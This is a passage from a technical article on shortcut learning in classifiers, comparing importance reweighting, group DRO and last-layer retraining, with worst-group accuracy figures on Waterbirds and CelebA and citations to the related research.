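| 10 | 0.525 | 0.477 | 0.429 |
| 256 | 0.626 | 0.527 | 0.429 |

With ω = 10, the classifier passes the reversed test until the loss on the cow on grass falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁶. With ω = 256, it passes until that loss falls to about 9 × 10⁻¹². Reweighting can therefore work throughout an ordinary run even though it has no effect on the limit.

In deep networks the effect can disappear within a training run of practical length. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the fraction of images classified as dogs. For each of 17 weightings, the researchers took a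 majority vote over nine runs, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image. Runs that differed only in the random seed agreed 78% of the time.

An l2 penalty restored some of the effect, which fits the formula above because the penalty stops s from growing. Batch normalisation also restored some of it, but dropout did not. These experiments weighted classes and contained no shortcut, but the argument about scores applies equally to minority examples. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account based on the implicit bias of gradient descent. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect appears early and fades on separable data.

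Removing ordinary examples, unlike giving them less weight, can remove support vectors and so change the limit. This may be part of why cutting CelebA down to equal groups helped a large network so much.

### Group-robust training and last-layer retraining

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. A group is a combination of label and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO usually helps the worst group more than reweighting does. The two-worlds argument doesn't apply to it because someone has labelled the groups. Those labels record one feature in world A and the other in world B, so the algorithm receives different information in each.

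Group DRO does not change the limit on separable data either. If the lowest score in a training set of n examples is m, the average exponential loss of the worst group lies between e^(−m)/n and e^(−m). When the weight vector is long, minimising this loss is therefore almost the same as maximising the lowest score, which gives the maximum-margin classifier. The method's benefit must come from a penalty on the weights, early stopping, or the path that training takes through a deep network.

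Last-layer retraining is based on the observation that a network which follows the shortcut has often learned the core as well. The method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) is to train the network as usual, keep everything except the last layer, and fit a new last layer on a small set in which the shortcut does not predict the label. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which uses half of the validation data to fit the new layer with an l1 penalty and the other half to choose the settings. Choosing the settings also requires group labels.

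The table compares these methods on Waterbirds. The ordinary and retrained networks come from *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), and both figures for group DRO come from *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which quotes the higher one from earlier work:

| Method | Information needed besides examples and labels | Worst-group accuracy |
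|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 72.9% |
| Group DRO, published figure | group of each training example | 91.4% |
| Group DRO, last layer only | group of each example used to fit the layer | 65.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | a small set without the correlation, and group labels to choose settings | 92.6% |
| Mirror descent with a chosen potential | where the shortcut is | no published result |

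The two results for group DRO are not directly comparable, because the lower one comes from refitting only the last layer, on features from a deliberately simple training run, and was measured on a different evaluation set. On CelebA the corresponding figures are 88.9% and 75.7%. The gap still shows that group labels alone don't guarantee a good result, which also depends heavily on the features and the training procedure.

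Last-layer retraining also has drawbacks. On the photographs of skin lesions, it raised accuracy for malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy for benign lesions without a patch dropped considerably and overall accuracy fell slightly. According to the paper reporting these results, the new layer may not ignore all the unwanted features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) identifies a problem with group DRO, which assumes each group will look the same later as it did in training. When the researchers changed the mix of bird species within the minority group of Waterbirds, most existing methods lost considerable worst-group accuracy.

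*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) considered whether the implicit bias of gradient descent explains why fitting one new layer helps so much, and found that most of the gain came from the better balance of groups in the held-out data. In Waterbirds, birds on the wrong background make up 5% of the training images but half of the validation images. A new layer is therefore fitted to validation images in which the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

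The choice of potential might still matter in the last layer. According to *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), linear classifiers trained by SGD-based methods on fixed Waterbirds features can differ drastically, and some have higher worst-group accuracy than others. Testing potentials would also take the least compute in this layer. The features are fixed, so the classifier is linear, and the margin theorems apply exactly whenever the features separate the data. Researchers could measure how widely the bird and the background are spread over the features, use this to predict which p should favour the bird, and then check the prediction on the worst group.
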